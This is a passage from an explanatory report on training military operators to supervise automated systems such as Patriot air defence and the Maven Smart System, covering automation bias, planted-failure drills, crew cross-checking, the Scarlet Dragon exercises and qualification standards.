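A trainee can finish a long course without seeing a rare failure. If a system errs at random in 1% of cases, a trainee who sees 200 cases has about a 13% chance (0.99^200) of seeing no errors. In a class of 30, about four people would never see the system fail, and about eight (27%) would see it fail exactly once. A trainee would need to see 299 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

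The odds are worse if the system fails in more than one way. If half its errors are missed threats and half are false labels, only 40% of trainees would see both kinds in 200 cases. The Berlin experiments on diagnostic aids suggest that trainees need to see both, because practice with one kind of failure did not protect people from the other.

Instructors can solve the problem by planting failures, but military training often shields trainees from difficulty. Klein and Pierce, whom Hawley and colleagues cite, criticise training that moves from easy tasks to hard ones while avoiding mistakes, because trainees learn from mistakes. They also criticise training that drills routines at the expense of problem solving. They call the result "experiosclerosis", in which crews mistake skill at routines for expertise. They want advanced scenarios to force crews to reconsider their plans, and want crews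 to rehearse known failures and imagine new ones.

Planting too many failures gives trainees a false idea of the real error rate. If an instructor makes 20 of 200 "target" labels false, the trainee sees an error rate of 10%. Under the earlier weights for wrongful strikes and missed targets, an operator with no other evidence should cancel a strike if the label has more than about a 9% chance of being false. A trainee who believed the classroom rate would therefore cancel every strike, even if the real rate were 1% and he should approve them.

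One way to limit the damage is to hold two kinds of session. In short drills, instructors would plant many failures and tell trainees that the rate was artificially high. In longer sessions, failures would come about as often as on duty, and trainees would practise staying alert while the system was nearly always correct. Telling trainees about the inflated rate is unlikely to be enough on its own, since Barg-Walkow and Rogers found in their warehouse experiment that people could misjudge an aid even after hearing its true reliability.

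Instructors should also plant cases that look suspicious but are correct. Otherwise trainees may learn that anything odd in an exercise is a trick, and cancel it without checking. Instructors also have to vary when problems occur, because a crew that expects trouble in the last ten minutes has learned the instructor's habits instead of how the system behaves.

### Who challenges the label?

The assistant in the invented exercise doubted the label but didn't say so. Patriot crews are supposed to have some protection against this. Soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that the identification process has enough redundancy that nobody has to identify a track alone. But a second person adds protection only if they check separately. If two operators each catch 60% of wrong labels and check independently, both will miss 16% of them (0.4 × 0.4). If the second assumes that the first has checked, the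 crew misses 40%.

Letting either operator veto the computer also means that more correct outputs are rejected. If each operator rejects 10% of correct outputs, together they will reject 19%, because both must accept an output. With the 90%-accurate system from the earlier example, the pair would let through 16 errors in 1,000 outputs and wrongly reject 171 correct ones, for a total of 187 errors, compared with 130 for one operator. This total counts all errors as equally bad, and a commander who feared wrongful strikes above all might accept the extra rejections. A better rule for most crews would be that a challenge starts another check, such as a second query or a call to headquarters, if there is time.

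Airlines faced a similar problem. In 1979, a NASA workshop drew attention to accidents in which pilots had flown competently but communicated or led badly. The training that followed, now called crew resource management, teaches a crew to use all the people, information and equipment available. Junior members practise speaking up, captains practise listening, and everyone watches the others for mistakes and overload. U.S. air traffic controllers use the same principles, and Hawley and colleagues suggest that air-defence crews may need similar training. The "forceful backup" that investigators found lacking on the Gettysburg is part of this teamwork.

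Crew members need to know each other's jobs to back each other up. Drzymala and colleagues found that Patriot soldiers considered "double-hatting" inevitable, meaning that one operator takes on another's tasks as well as their own. An operator who does not understand the second job may accept a recommendation to fire because he cannot judge it, and even one who does understand it may not have enough attention for both jobs. Crews can prepare by swapping seats, or by running a scenario in which one member has to leave halfway through.

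The soldiers were less worried about automation bias. When asked to rank eight problems by how much they could harm a mission, they gave an incomplete understanding of the system an average score of 6.9 out of 8, and automation bias 3.0. Most said that the Army's emphasis on the dangers had ensured that they would not simply defer to the computer. Warrant officers with technical expertise were more concerned than other soldiers, though the groups were too small for a reliable comparison. A planted false label would test the soldiers' confidence better than an interview.

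### The Navy's research on teams

After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers studied how teams in a warship's combat information centre make decisions when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous, and tested new training and displays.

In one experiment, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught Navy teams to notice signs of rising stress and change how they coordinated, for example by passing on information before anyone asked for it. The trained teams improved in simulated air-defence scenarios and did better than teams without the training. In the invented exercise, an assistant with this habit would have announced the track's speed as soon as she saw it, without first checking whether the officer knew it.

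Hawley and colleagues cite Steve Kozlowski, who argued that leaders have to turn individuals into a team, let roles shift as the situation changes, and help the crew learn from its own performance. An officer who always takes over the hardest task may look helpful but prevents the assistant from learning it. Hawley and colleagues add that crew members must first be competent and then spend time working together, so a few lessons on communication cannot make up for members not understanding the air battle.

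Better results in a simulator do not guarantee that a team will hold fire in a real fight, and each new crew has to learn the habits for itself. The Gettysburg's crew lacked them more than thirty years after the Vincennes shootdown.

### What simulators can teach by accident

Simulators let crews safely make mistakes that would be fatal in real operations, but they may also teach trainees to trust faulty equipment. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, warn that simulator training for ship operators can foster "implicit trust" in automation. In one experiment they review, 82.5% of cadets said they trusted their systems only slightly, yet many participants kept trusting compromised equipment in the simulator. The reviewers attribute this partly to instructors having set up the equipment, because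 trainees seldom questioned the instructors' settings.

That explanation is plausible, but the trainees may have brought the same trust from real ships. Either way, instructors can guard against that trust by occasionally leaving a setting wrong for the crew to find before the exercise begins. An air-defence crew could practise checking the operating mode, the launchers' status and the identification codes, all of which mattered in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

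A Newcastle University experiment, *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), shows how easily people in a simulator can miss a fault. Sixty seafarers, half of them qualified officers and half experienced cadets, each kept a 30-minute watch on a ship under autopilot while doing paperwork. Partway through, a compass began to drift and the ship slowly turned off course, but the display linked to that compass still showed the planned heading. Only 30% of the seafarers noticed, half of them before a final alarm sounded, and three people diagnosed the fault correctly.

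Before the watch, each seafarer saw one of two five-minute videos. One explained situation awareness, automation bias and complacency. The other covered autopilots, electronic charts and radar, and how autonomous ships might use them. Half of those who saw the first video noticed the fault, compared with 10% of those who saw the second.

This is a surprisingly large difference for a five-minute video, especially since warnings worked much less well than experience of failures in the Berlin experiments. But the seafarers went straight from the video to the simulator, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would last a week. It also had no group that saw neither video, so part of the difference may have come from the technical video making some people more trusting. Even among the seafarers who saw the more helpful video, half missed the fault.

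Real watches are also much longer. A navigational watch lasts at least four hours, and Drzymala and colleagues report that Patriot operators typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time in a war zone. They conclude that vigilance is hard to train outside deployments, because soldiers rarely monitor a system for that long anywhere else. People in a short exercise also expect something to happen, and the Newcastle researchers thought even fewer seafarers would have noticed the fault at sea.

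Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans during normal shifts, which lets them test screeners who are bored and tired. An army could hardly put a false missile on the screen of a battery with live launchers. It could instead run a simulator for a full shift and plant a single false label during the eleventh hour, but testing that one decision would occupy a crew and an instructor for a day.

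## How units get from first use to full use

A Patriot crew is small enough to train together in one simulator, but targeting software such as Maven Smart System serves an entire headquarters. To get much out of it, the intelligence analysts, the officers who choose targets and the units that fire at them all have to change how they work together. The best-documented attempt to do this is by the U.S. Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Its soldiers have practised with Maven since 2020 and have become far faster at passing targets to weapons, but it is much less clear how well they have learned to recognise when Maven is wrong.

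### What Maven does

A targeting staff has to find possible targets, identify and locate them, rule out those it may not lawfully attack, rank the rest, and assign each one to a unit that can hit it. After a strike, analysts assess the damage. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains how Maven supports these steps. The software collects data from satellites and other sensors, and its computer-vision algorithms highlight objects for analysts to review. It then sends proposed targets up the chain of command for approval and on to a firing unit, and stores the damage assessments. A shared map shows targets and friendly forces, and each user sees only what their role and clearance allow. Without Maven, the staff do most of this by hand, which Probasco calls inefficient and prone to error.

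The software also changes people's roles. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, told Hendrix (2026) that people had been involved at six points in the decision cycle. When she did her reporting in 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing them at three of these points, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

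### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

In 2020 the corps' commander, General Michael Kurilla, told his staff to make it the Army's first "AI-enabled corps", according to MeriTalk (2024). They started a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began as a table-top exercise in the headquarters basement. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the first live round, in which an algorithm searched commercial satellite images of the base for an inflatable tank standing in the open. The system passed the tank's position to a Marine missile unit, which hit it. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) instead describes a decommissioned tank and an Army rocket launcher, and adds that soldiers confirmed the identification before the strike. The two accounts may describe different trials, but in each the task was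 easy, with a single target on the soldiers' own base.

Later rounds were harder. According to C4ISRNET's *Army's Scarlet Dragon uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* (2021), the corps practised operations across land, air and other domains in March 2021. In June, it doubled the number of units and platforms and tested whether the services' systems could work together. In October, the software searched 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia. Bad weather stopped aircraft from dropping the two bombs meant to end the exercise, but the staff completed the earlier steps.

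The October round also tested new sources of data. Two companies sent satellite images directly to Army terminals, an Army official confirmed to Breaking Defense (2021), and participants tried radar imagery, which works in bad weather. The added data needed more bandwidth than the corps had. Colonel Melissa Solsbury, the corps's chief data officer, said in Nextgov's *One Army corps sees data education as the foundation of AI-enabled targeting* (2021) that the staff responded by making poor communications a training objective.

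NATO allies joined Scarlet Dragon in early 2023, when the corps was also trying to share data across all its staff functions, according to the U.S. Army's *Data-centric exercise showcases joint capabilities, lethality*. By December 2025, the exercise ran three times a year. In *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*, St Clair (2025) describes how soldiers that month practised moving a rocket launcher by transport aircraft while it received target data from Maven. Air-defence crews combined their tracks of drones and helicopters into a shared picture. The corps planned to take the series to Japan in 2026.

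### Who measured the improvement

In the first round, a "digital target pass", in which the system finds a target and sends it to a weapon, took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours. By August 2024, it took less than one minute. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, gave both figures at a conference that month, so they are the corps' own measurements. Probasco's study, published the same month, does not include them.

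The starting figure came from soldiers using a new system for the first time, so almost any rehearsal would have reduced it. Progress still seems to have been slow at first. Solsbury said in October 2021 that the time to move data from sensor to weapon had fallen by nearly 50%. If she was measuring the same thing as Cogbill, passing a target still took more than six hours after four rounds.

It is also unclear whether the final minute includes the time an analyst spends checking the target and a commander spends approving it. If it covers only the transfer of data, it is little evidence of the operators' skill, but if it also includes checking and approval, they have almost no time to think.

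The other well-known figure comes from Probasco, who reports that the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people consider the most efficient in U.S. military history. The 2003 cell had the support of more than 2,000 staff, while the corps used about 20. Probasco did not publish the comparison behind the claim. The corps gave her team data, interviews and access to its exercises under a formal agreement. It was attacking practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. The figure of 20 covers the people in the targeting cell and may not include the company engineers who helped them.

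These figures measure speed and staffing, not accuracy. According to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, the analysts who outperformed Maven in the figures reported in 2024 worked with this same corps. The unit that had become so fast was therefore using a system less accurate than its own analysts.

Army leaders hope that a unit will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target, which would leave even less time for checking. Twenty people could spend an average of 72 seconds on each decision, or 36 seconds each if two people had to review it. If 1% of the decisions led to a wrongful strike, the unit would make ten such strikes an hour. A cell that made 50 decisions an hour with the same error rate would make one every two hours.

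### Why the corps got faster

The software, the soldiers' skill and the procedures all changed between 2020 and 2024, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But Probasco's interviews and Manson's reporting suggest how each might have helped.

The corps tied its exercises to a 90-day cycle in which companies developed a new version of the software, soldiers tried it, and the companies used their feedback in the next version. Kurilla judged the team by how efficiently it handled targets, not by whether it had delivered planned features, so the team was free to drop ideas that failed. An imagery technician told St Clair that the exercise had no "defined timelines or deliverables". That freedom helps soldiers discover unplanned uses, but it also makes results hard to compare between rounds.

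Engineers worked beside the soldiers in exercises and on deployments abroad, teaching them to use the system and noting what frustrated them. Many soldiers were sceptical at first, but Probasco found that experience with the system changed their minds.

An earlier trial in Somalia suggests that one person can help bring analysts back to a tool they have abandoned. According to Manson, Maven's first algorithms there assessed each frame of drone video separately, so their labels flickered on and off, and they labelled everything in view. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using them. The Maven team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to join them. This helper persuaded them to try the algorithms again and helped to fine-tune the display, including whether to mark a person with a box or cover them with a blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.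 Eventually an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. The analysts had gained a better display as well as a colleague, so the case does not show how much difference the colleague made alone.

The corps also reorganised the work. The Army had originally assigned Project Maven to an intelligence brigade, but Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the project, wanted to connect intelligence directly to the people planning attacks. He partnered with Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who became the corps' AI fires officer, responsible for bringing Maven to the artillery. The change caused friction between the intelligence and artillery communities, partly over money. But faster software would have achieved little if analysts still had to send their findings through a separate intelligence process before they reached the gunners.

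### Teaching soldiers to handle data and build tools

Reorganising the work did not make staff officers share what they knew. In the C4ISRNET article, Solsbury complained that brigade staff officers hoarded data and did not understand how it could add to a larger picture. The corps set up Project Ridgway, a programme of data training and data management, to change this. "Don't start with buying the widget," advised Solsbury, who wanted soldiers to learn to use and value data first.

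Federal News Network describes the courses offered in 2021. Soldiers could take a four-hour introduction designed with West Point. Another programme offered 90 credit hours of study to 150 people each quarter. Soldiers who could already code went to a boot camp and then worked with special operations experts for about six months. Colonel Dan Kearney, another corps officer, compared data literacy to rifle marksmanship, in which every soldier has to qualify. The corps was far from that standard, since the 90-credit-hour programme had places each year for about one in 150 of its 92,000 soldiers.

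Data literacy could help an operator notice that a vehicle's reported position is a day old, or that two units have counted the same vehicle. But the operator would not learn from it how often an algorithm mistakes a tractor for a tank. It is hard to find public evidence that Ridgway's graduates used Maven better than other soldiers.

Some soldiers have moved on to building their own tools inside Maven. DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools* describes how Warrant Officer Charles Davis, the chief maintenance officer of an intelligence battalion at Fort Bragg, built tools that give commanders a live view of the battalion's people and equipment. Davis had never used Maven before 2025, but he said "no one told me I couldn't". The battalion must be able to deploy within 18 hours, so its commanders need to know what is ready.

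The 10th Mountain Division, at Fort Drum in New York, turned this kind of initiative into a five-day course. The course had trained more than 75 people by June 2026, according to *Building the Builders* (Carmichael, 2026). Its students made a drone tracker, a medical picture of the battlefield, and a targeting dashboard connected to intelligence feeds.

The Army then adopted the course. *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (Stenson, 2026) describes the first pilot, at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in May 2026. Instructors from 11 Army training centres brought problems from their own units, learned to import, transform and display data, and finished with a project. Most were expected to go home and teach the course to soldiers. One participant, who admitted that he did not yet know how to use the software, wanted to automate the writing of operations orders and replicate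 the expertise of more than 250 specialists.

Someone who builds a tool has an advantage over an operator who receives it finished, because the builder knows where its data come from. But soldiers change jobs, and the next officer may inherit a dashboard that nobody can explain. Job changes can also make it harder to build the right tool. In spring 2026, 130 students at the Army's staff college built AI agents for the units they were about to join, according to the U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*. Some of them may have been guessing at what those units needed.

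Mistakes also matter more in some tools than in others. An error in a maintenance tracker might leave a truck behind, while outdated data in a targeting dashboard could lead to a missile strike on a place the target has already left. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, told DefenseScoop that technical safeguards usually catch soldiers who try something unsuitable. The Army also took one soldier-made tool offline to review its security and governance. Those checks might not reveal wrong answers, so a unit should also test a tool on cases whose answers the unit already knows.

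### V Corps and forces outside the United States

V Corps, another Army headquarters, used Maven in a large simulated defence of NATO's eastern flank in March 2026. *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026), an Army article, calls the benefits "immediate and tangible" but gives no figures, so nobody can compare them with those of XVIII Airborne Corps.

The article is more useful on the corps's difficulties. Major Jeffrey Wilson, an operations research officer, warned that AI tools need instructions, definitions and data that match how a unit really works. Otherwise their results may be inconsistent or impossible to act on. The corps also found "pockets of innovation" in an aviation brigade, a cavalry regiment and an artillery brigade, and Wilson wanted to bring these efforts together so that units did not duplicate each other's work.

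Wilson wants specialists to fit AI software to each unit so that it is simple to use and not every soldier has to become an AI expert. This is quicker than teaching thousands of people to build tools, and it suits a headquarters whose staff are already busy. But a simple screen can hide the age and source of its data, which operators need to judge a recommendation.

Little public evidence shows how a foreign headquarters has learned to use such a system. The closest case is Ukraine in 2022, when XVIII Airborne Corps helped staff an American targeting cell. Bateman and Manson write that the Americans sent locations to Ukrainian forces, who sometimes acted on them within seconds. The Ukrainians thus learned to act quickly on the system's output, while the Americans operated the software and had it retrained.

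### When a unit uses too little

Six years after Scarlet Dragon began at Fort Bragg, many soldiers there still used only part of Maven. Jacob Rodriguez, who leads a training team at the base, told Stenson that commanders wanted more than "just managing a map". They wanted to collect data and create data sets, but many of their soldiers did not know how. This is one trainer's impression, but it suggests that skill in a targeting cell does not automatically spread to the units around it.

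Such under-use is a failure in its own right, because the unit carries the burden of the system but gets little of the benefit. Staff may enter information into Maven and then copy it onto slides by hand. A commander may assume that the headquarters can use a function it has never practised, and first ask for that function in a crisis. Analysts who ignore the algorithms may also miss something important, such as the person in the bushes in Somalia.

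Full use could extend well beyond targeting. CSET later studied how similar software might help with ammunition resupply and with planning daily air missions, a process that has followed a 72-hour timeline for decades. It concluded that the software could make both tasks faster and less labour-intensive, though with new risks.

Leaving a function off can also be the right decision. Probasco found that soldiers disabled algorithms when they noticed a drop in accuracy, and she suggests their scepticism was justified. A trainer reading a log of mouse clicks could not tell these soldiers from others who had never found the function. The trainer could find out by asking soldiers what the function does, when they last tried it, and what went wrong.

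### What success teaches

Soldiers came to accept Maven because they saw it work, but its success can also make them stop checking its output. GZERO Media (2026) summarises Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first, came to accept the system, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". He had little information about why the machine had flagged each target. The anecdote does not show how many of those targets were wrong, but it fits the Berlin experiments, in which people who had not seen an aid fail were more likely to follow its wrong diagnosis.

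Exercises can encourage this habit if they reward the wrong thing. In the first round of Scarlet Dragon, an algorithm labeled an inflatable tank as a target, which led to a successful strike. In wartime that label would have been a mistake, because armies use inflatable tanks as decoys.

The corps did learn about some of Maven's limits. Soldiers told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with developers to improve it. But a change in the weather is easy to see and gives soldiers a reason to look more closely. They are less likely to notice when an algorithm mislabels an ordinary farm vehicle on a clear day.

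Soldiers could learn those limits at Scarlet Dragon too, because its planners know what is on the range. The planners could place decoys and harmless vehicles among the real targets, then report wrongful strikes and missed targets alongside the time taken. Soldiers would see which mistakes they had approved, and the corps would know whether its faster process was also accurate. Nobody has published such scores for the exercises.

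### Can people and AI learn from each other?

In Scarlet Dragon, soldiers learned about the software while developers improved it every few months. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) proposes making this two-way learning continuous. The AI would explain its reasoning and uncertainty, the operator would correct it, and both would adapt during the mission. The AI would gain authority as the operator's trust and the team's shared understanding of the situation grew, and would lose authority as conditions became more uncertain.

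Maathuis and Cools express this as a set of equations. In their example, the rate at which the AI's authority changes is

0.45 × *T* + 0.35 × *S* − 0.25 × *σ*

where *T* is trust, *S* is shared situation awareness and *σ* is uncertainty. The starting values are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, which give a rate of 0.18, so the AI gains authority at first. The last two terms cancel out exactly, which means that trust alone drives the initial increase. A larger weight on uncertainty would have made the AI more cautious from the start.

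They tested the model in one computer simulation, with no human participants. In it, an operator and an AI spend an hour planning a cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city, and must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Both learn during the first half-hour. Then trust collapses and the AI loses its authority. The attack's score is acceptable for only 44% of the hour, and the model's output is a recommendation to delay, abandon or replan the attack.

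Maathuis and Cools take this as evidence that the model is effective, because it behaves as military doctrine would suggest. But they wrote the equations and chose the values, so the simulation shows only what follows from their assumptions. One especially odd assumption is that the attack's military advantage falls when the AI loses authority, although disabling an air-defence network for an hour gives the same advantage whoever planned it.

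Continuous learning could also make supervision harder. An operator's mental model would go out of date whenever the AI adapted, possibly in the middle of a mission. If the AI learned from approvals, an operator who clicked "accept" without checking would teach it that its mistakes were correct.

Maathuis and Cools cite a more informative test, published in 2025, in which Karel van den Bosch and colleagues used a simulated search-and-rescue task to study how people and a robot learn to work together. Structured co-learning helped people understand their robot partner, but the teams did not necessarily perform better.

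## How long qualification takes and how skill is kept

In 2006, a U.S. soldier could qualify for a Patriot console in about nine months, while an Israeli officer needed at least 31 months to take charge of one. Qualification is a formal decision, based on a test, that an operator may work unsupervised. Its value depends on what the test covers and on how much skill operators keep when they go months without practice, change jobs or receive new software.

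### Training times in 2006

Hawley and colleagues compared U.S. Patriot crews with Israeli crews and with American en route air traffic controllers, who direct aircraft between airports. They considered the controllers' job similar to a Patriot operator's, though with a different purpose. Two people, a control officer and a control assistant, work at a Patriot battery's consoles. The table gives the shortest time to qualify for each job.

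| Job | Stages | Shortest total |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. control officer | 4 months at school, 4 with a unit | 8 months |
| U.S. control assistant | 19 weeks at school, 4 months with a unit | 9 months |
| Israeli control assistant, upper grade | 4-month course, 4 months as a junior, 2-month course | 10 months |
| Israeli control officer, upper grade | All of the above, 7 months of officer courses, a year with a unit, 2-month tactics course | 31 months |
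| U.S. en route controller | 4 months at an academy, 2 years as an apprentice | 28 months |

The U.S. Patriot figures are estimates from people who knew the training. More than half of the assistants' school course dealt with maintenance, which left at most about nine weeks for learning to fight the air battle.

Israeli trainees studied only the air battle. After the first course, a junior assistant could watch in the control station under supervision and did other work around the battery. He stayed in that grade for four months to a year, depending on how quickly he improved. The best sergeants could train as officers. Before joining a crew that answered real alerts, a new control officer spent a year with the unit, practising mostly on simulators, and took the tactics course. Operators kept taking hands-on exams after they qualified, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically.

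The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested air traffic controllers' aptitude before admitting them. At its academy, each student had about two instructors, usually retired controllers. One coached the student during simulated traffic while the other checked individual skills. Graduates spent two to three years as apprentices at their own centre, depending on how complex its airspace was. To work alone, they had to perform to the required standard and satisfy a mentor that they were ready. Controllers who moved to another centre started the apprenticeship again, although experienced people could finish faster.

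Hawley and colleagues say that both organisations kept trainees in preparation more than three times as long as the U.S. Army did. That is true of the officers, but an Israeli assistant could reach the upper grade in only one month more than an American needed to qualify. The Israeli officer's 31 months also include his earlier service as an assistant and a general course for officers. Junior assistants had other duties too, so they did not spend all of their training time practising.

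Hawley and colleagues also cite the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who estimated that reaching the lowest level of expertise in a complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or 48 hours a week for two years. At that pace, a U.S. control officer would get about 1,700 hours in eight months, even if he did nothing but practise. Other researchers estimate that becoming an expert takes 10,000 hours, so neither number is precise enough to set the length of a course.

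Two organisations with similar jobs chose much longer preparation, but the comparison does not include how many mistakes each group made after qualifying, so it cannot show whether the extra months made their operators better. Hawley and colleagues did not claim that either organisation had found the right length, and wanted the Army to study the question.

### What has changed since

Those figures are twenty years old, and Israel and the FAA may have changed their training. The American school course for control assistants has barely grown. The U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019) gives its length as almost 20 weeks, and Fort Sill's *AIT Advanced Individual Training*, an undated recruiting page, lists 20 weeks. This fits Hawley's complaint that the Army did not substantially lengthen its training after the 2003 shootdowns.

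One group of Ukrainian soldiers finished much sooner, completing a Patriot course at Fort Sill in ten weeks, according to Defense News' *Ukrainian soldiers near finish of Patriot missile training in Oklahoma* (2023). They had air-defence experience from the war, and the base's commander described them as hand-picked. They also took separate courses depending on whether they would fight the air battle, operate the launchers or maintain the equipment.

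The ten-week course added a new machine to a job that many of the students already knew, so its length is a poor guide to how long a recruit needs. A trainer praised the students' ability to adapt, and the article's example is that they made repairs in about 20 minutes that would usually have taken days of waiting. Fast repairs are valuable in a war, but they don't show how well the operators could judge a doubtful label.

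### Eight hours for Maven

The Army planned a far shorter course for soldiers who operate Maven Smart System. In March 2026, instructors at Fort Leavenworth were developing a standard eight-hour, hands-on course, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026). The course was meant to help commanders make better-informed decisions faster. Mike Clowser, who led the training plan, said units were receiving Maven so fast that the Army needed to deliver training as quickly as possible.

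Comparing Maven's eight hours of training directly with the Patriot course's nine months would be misleading, because a Patriot recruit has to learn both air defence and the equipment. Intelligence analysts and artillery officers have already learned their profession when they come to Maven. Many other users only need to update a map or check where units are, and eight hours may be plenty for a supply officer who looks up ammunition stocks. Maven's recommendations also usually pass through several people before anyone fires, whereas a Patriot crew may have a minute to decide.

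The same course would be a weak basis for letting someone approve targets. It might teach an analyst to open a recommendation and see its sources, but he would also need to practise on wrong recommendations in different conditions and be tested on whether he catches them. A busy headquarters may treat one certificate as permission for every task. It could avoid this by qualifying people separately for each role, with a short check for those who manage the map and a much harder test for those who review targets.

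The Army intended to offer more training than the eight hours. The staff college planned to add Maven to its core course for mid-career officers, and other instructors were preparing a course on building tools. The Army meant to combine these efforts in one training plan.

### Completing a course and meeting a standard

An army can let trainees leave a course after a fixed time or once they reach a standard. Suppose three trainees need nine, 12 and 16 weeks to learn to judge tracks reliably, and the course lasts 12 weeks. The first wastes three weeks, and the third goes to a unit four weeks before reaching the standard. If each trainee instead stayed until they reached the standard, all three would leave equally capable, but the unit would not know when to expect them.

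When training lasts until trainees are proficient, an army cannot be sure how long it will take, which makes it harder to fill posts and book simulators. Hawley and colleagues still prefer this approach, because a fixed-length course leaves some trainees with gaps in skill that appear on duty.

Patriot units combine tests with deadlines as they work through twelve numbered stages called gunnery tables. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) describes one battalion's schedule. A new soldier had 90 days to finish the four basic tables, which ended with a light air battle. By day 180, he had to pass Table VIII as part of a crew, in a medium-intensity air battle. The advanced tables ended with a heavy air battle by day 270. At each stage, soldiers also needed a "go" (a pass) on every task for their position and had to show that they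 knew the tactics.

The battalion's programme was better than counting hours, and Hawley and Mares thought its structure was excellent, but they considered its timetable too short for operators to become expert. Deadlines also create pressure to pass people. If a commander has to report a certain number of ready crews on day 180, an evaluator may find it hard to fail a crew.

People disagree about what a pass at Table VIII proves. In the U.S. Army's *1-62 ADA completes gunnery certification*, a soldier named Timmons says it means a unit is "trained and ready to assume a real world mission". Soldiers and specialists whom researchers interviewed after the 2003 shootdowns often called it a "learners permit". Hawley and Mares agree, and believe that a crew at this level can handle a battle in which things are what they seem but may struggle when the evidence is ambiguous. They also identify Table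 VIII as the "limited standard" that the Army's board of inquiry condemned.

Part of the disagreement comes from testing several skills under one name. To pass Table VIII, a battery also has to pack up its equipment, move and set up again. DVIDS's *An Air Defense Tactician from 1-62 ADA highlights the importance* (2026) describes the training for it as a way to move, set up and take down Patriot's parts quickly. A battery that cannot move will not survive long, so this deserves a test. But a crew's speed at raising an antenna is no evidence that it will question a false missile track, so a commander needs to see the two results separately.

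### What a test of supervision should contain

Hawley and Mares want crews to demonstrate their skill in benchmark scenarios, which have stated objectives and a known level of difficulty. Each scenario covers a whole air battle, and every unit applies the same standard. Scenarios for supervising operators should include the kinds of planted errors, suspicious but correct cases and hidden equipment faults used in good training. The examiner should also question the operators afterwards to find out whether they made right decisions by luck.

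The timing of tests should be hard to predict. In its 2017 review of Patriot, DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, recommended that the Army launch test targets without warning within long windows, and that it use test units with a realistic mix of skill. These recommendations concern tests of the weapon, but they suit tests of operators too. Testing only a unit's best crew, for example, would show little about how its other crews perform.

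A test also needs enough wrong recommendations to distinguish good operators from weak ones. If the pass mark is to catch 80% of them and the test contains five, an operator who usually catches only 60% has a 34% chance of passing. With 20 in the test, that chance falls to 5%. An operator who usually catches 90% passes either test more than nine times out of ten. Examiners would have to spread the 20 wrong recommendations over several scenarios to keep trainees from expecting them. They also have to limit how many correct recommendations the operator may reject.

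Failing an exam must also have consequences. Under the Israeli rule, an operator who failed automatically came off alert duty. This prevents a commander who is short of people from excusing the failure. The rule works only if the unit has enough qualified operators to cover for those who fail. Otherwise, the unit will be tempted to make the exam easier.

### The case for easier systems

Good automation can reduce the skill a job requires. Crews who enter coordinates for a guided bomb, for example, do not need a bombardier's skill with a bombsight. A country at war may also have to train thousands of operators in weeks, and an army that insisted on 5,000 hours of practice might run out of people before new operators qualified.

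Better design can shorten training on older systems as well. In June 2022, the Army began testing a Patriot upgrade with a simpler interface. Dale (2022) writes in *Air Defenders Test Newest Patriot Missile Upgrades* that it would let soldiers train faster. Sergeant Angel Quinones, an operator who took part, said that new soldiers once had to memorise a whole database but "just need to know key words now". Memorising where to find information does little for an operator's judgement. If the new design saves that time, instructors could use it for training on difficult air battles.

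Hawley nevertheless calls the idea that more automated systems need less human expertise one of the most common myths about automation. One reason he gives is that such systems tend to be more complex, which can make the skills harder to learn and retain. His argument applies best to systems like Patriot, in which someone has to step in when the computer is wrong, and less to functions that work reliably and need nobody to take over, such as guiding an interceptor in flight.

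Both sides can be right because they often mean different skills. Some small attack drones now have AI terminal guidance, which steers them through the last part of the flight after the pilot has picked a target. Without it, the pilot has to keep a fast aircraft on course by hand, perhaps over a failing radio link, which takes a lot of practice. With it, a beginner may hit the target about as often as an experienced pilot. But the guidance will steer the drone just as accurately into a decoy or a farmer's van as into an enemy truck, so the pilot still has to identify the vehicle on the screen.

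Suppose pilots choose the wrong target in 10% of attacks. If 30% of their drones hit, 100 attacks destroy 27 correct targets and three wrong ones. If terminal guidance raises the hit rate to 80%, the same 100 attacks destroy 72 correct targets and eight wrong ones. The share of wrong targets is still 10%, because the guidance improved only the steering. An army could shorten the flying lessons, but it would have to keep the lessons on recognising targets. It would have to lengthen those if the easier controls brought in pilots with less military experience.

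Anyone who claims that a system needs less training should therefore say which skill has become easier. Quinones was talking about how quickly soldiers could learn the interface. To find out whether the upgrade also made supervision easier, the Army could train one group of beginners on the old version and another on the new one for the same number of hours, then see which group caught more false labels.

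### Losing skill after the test

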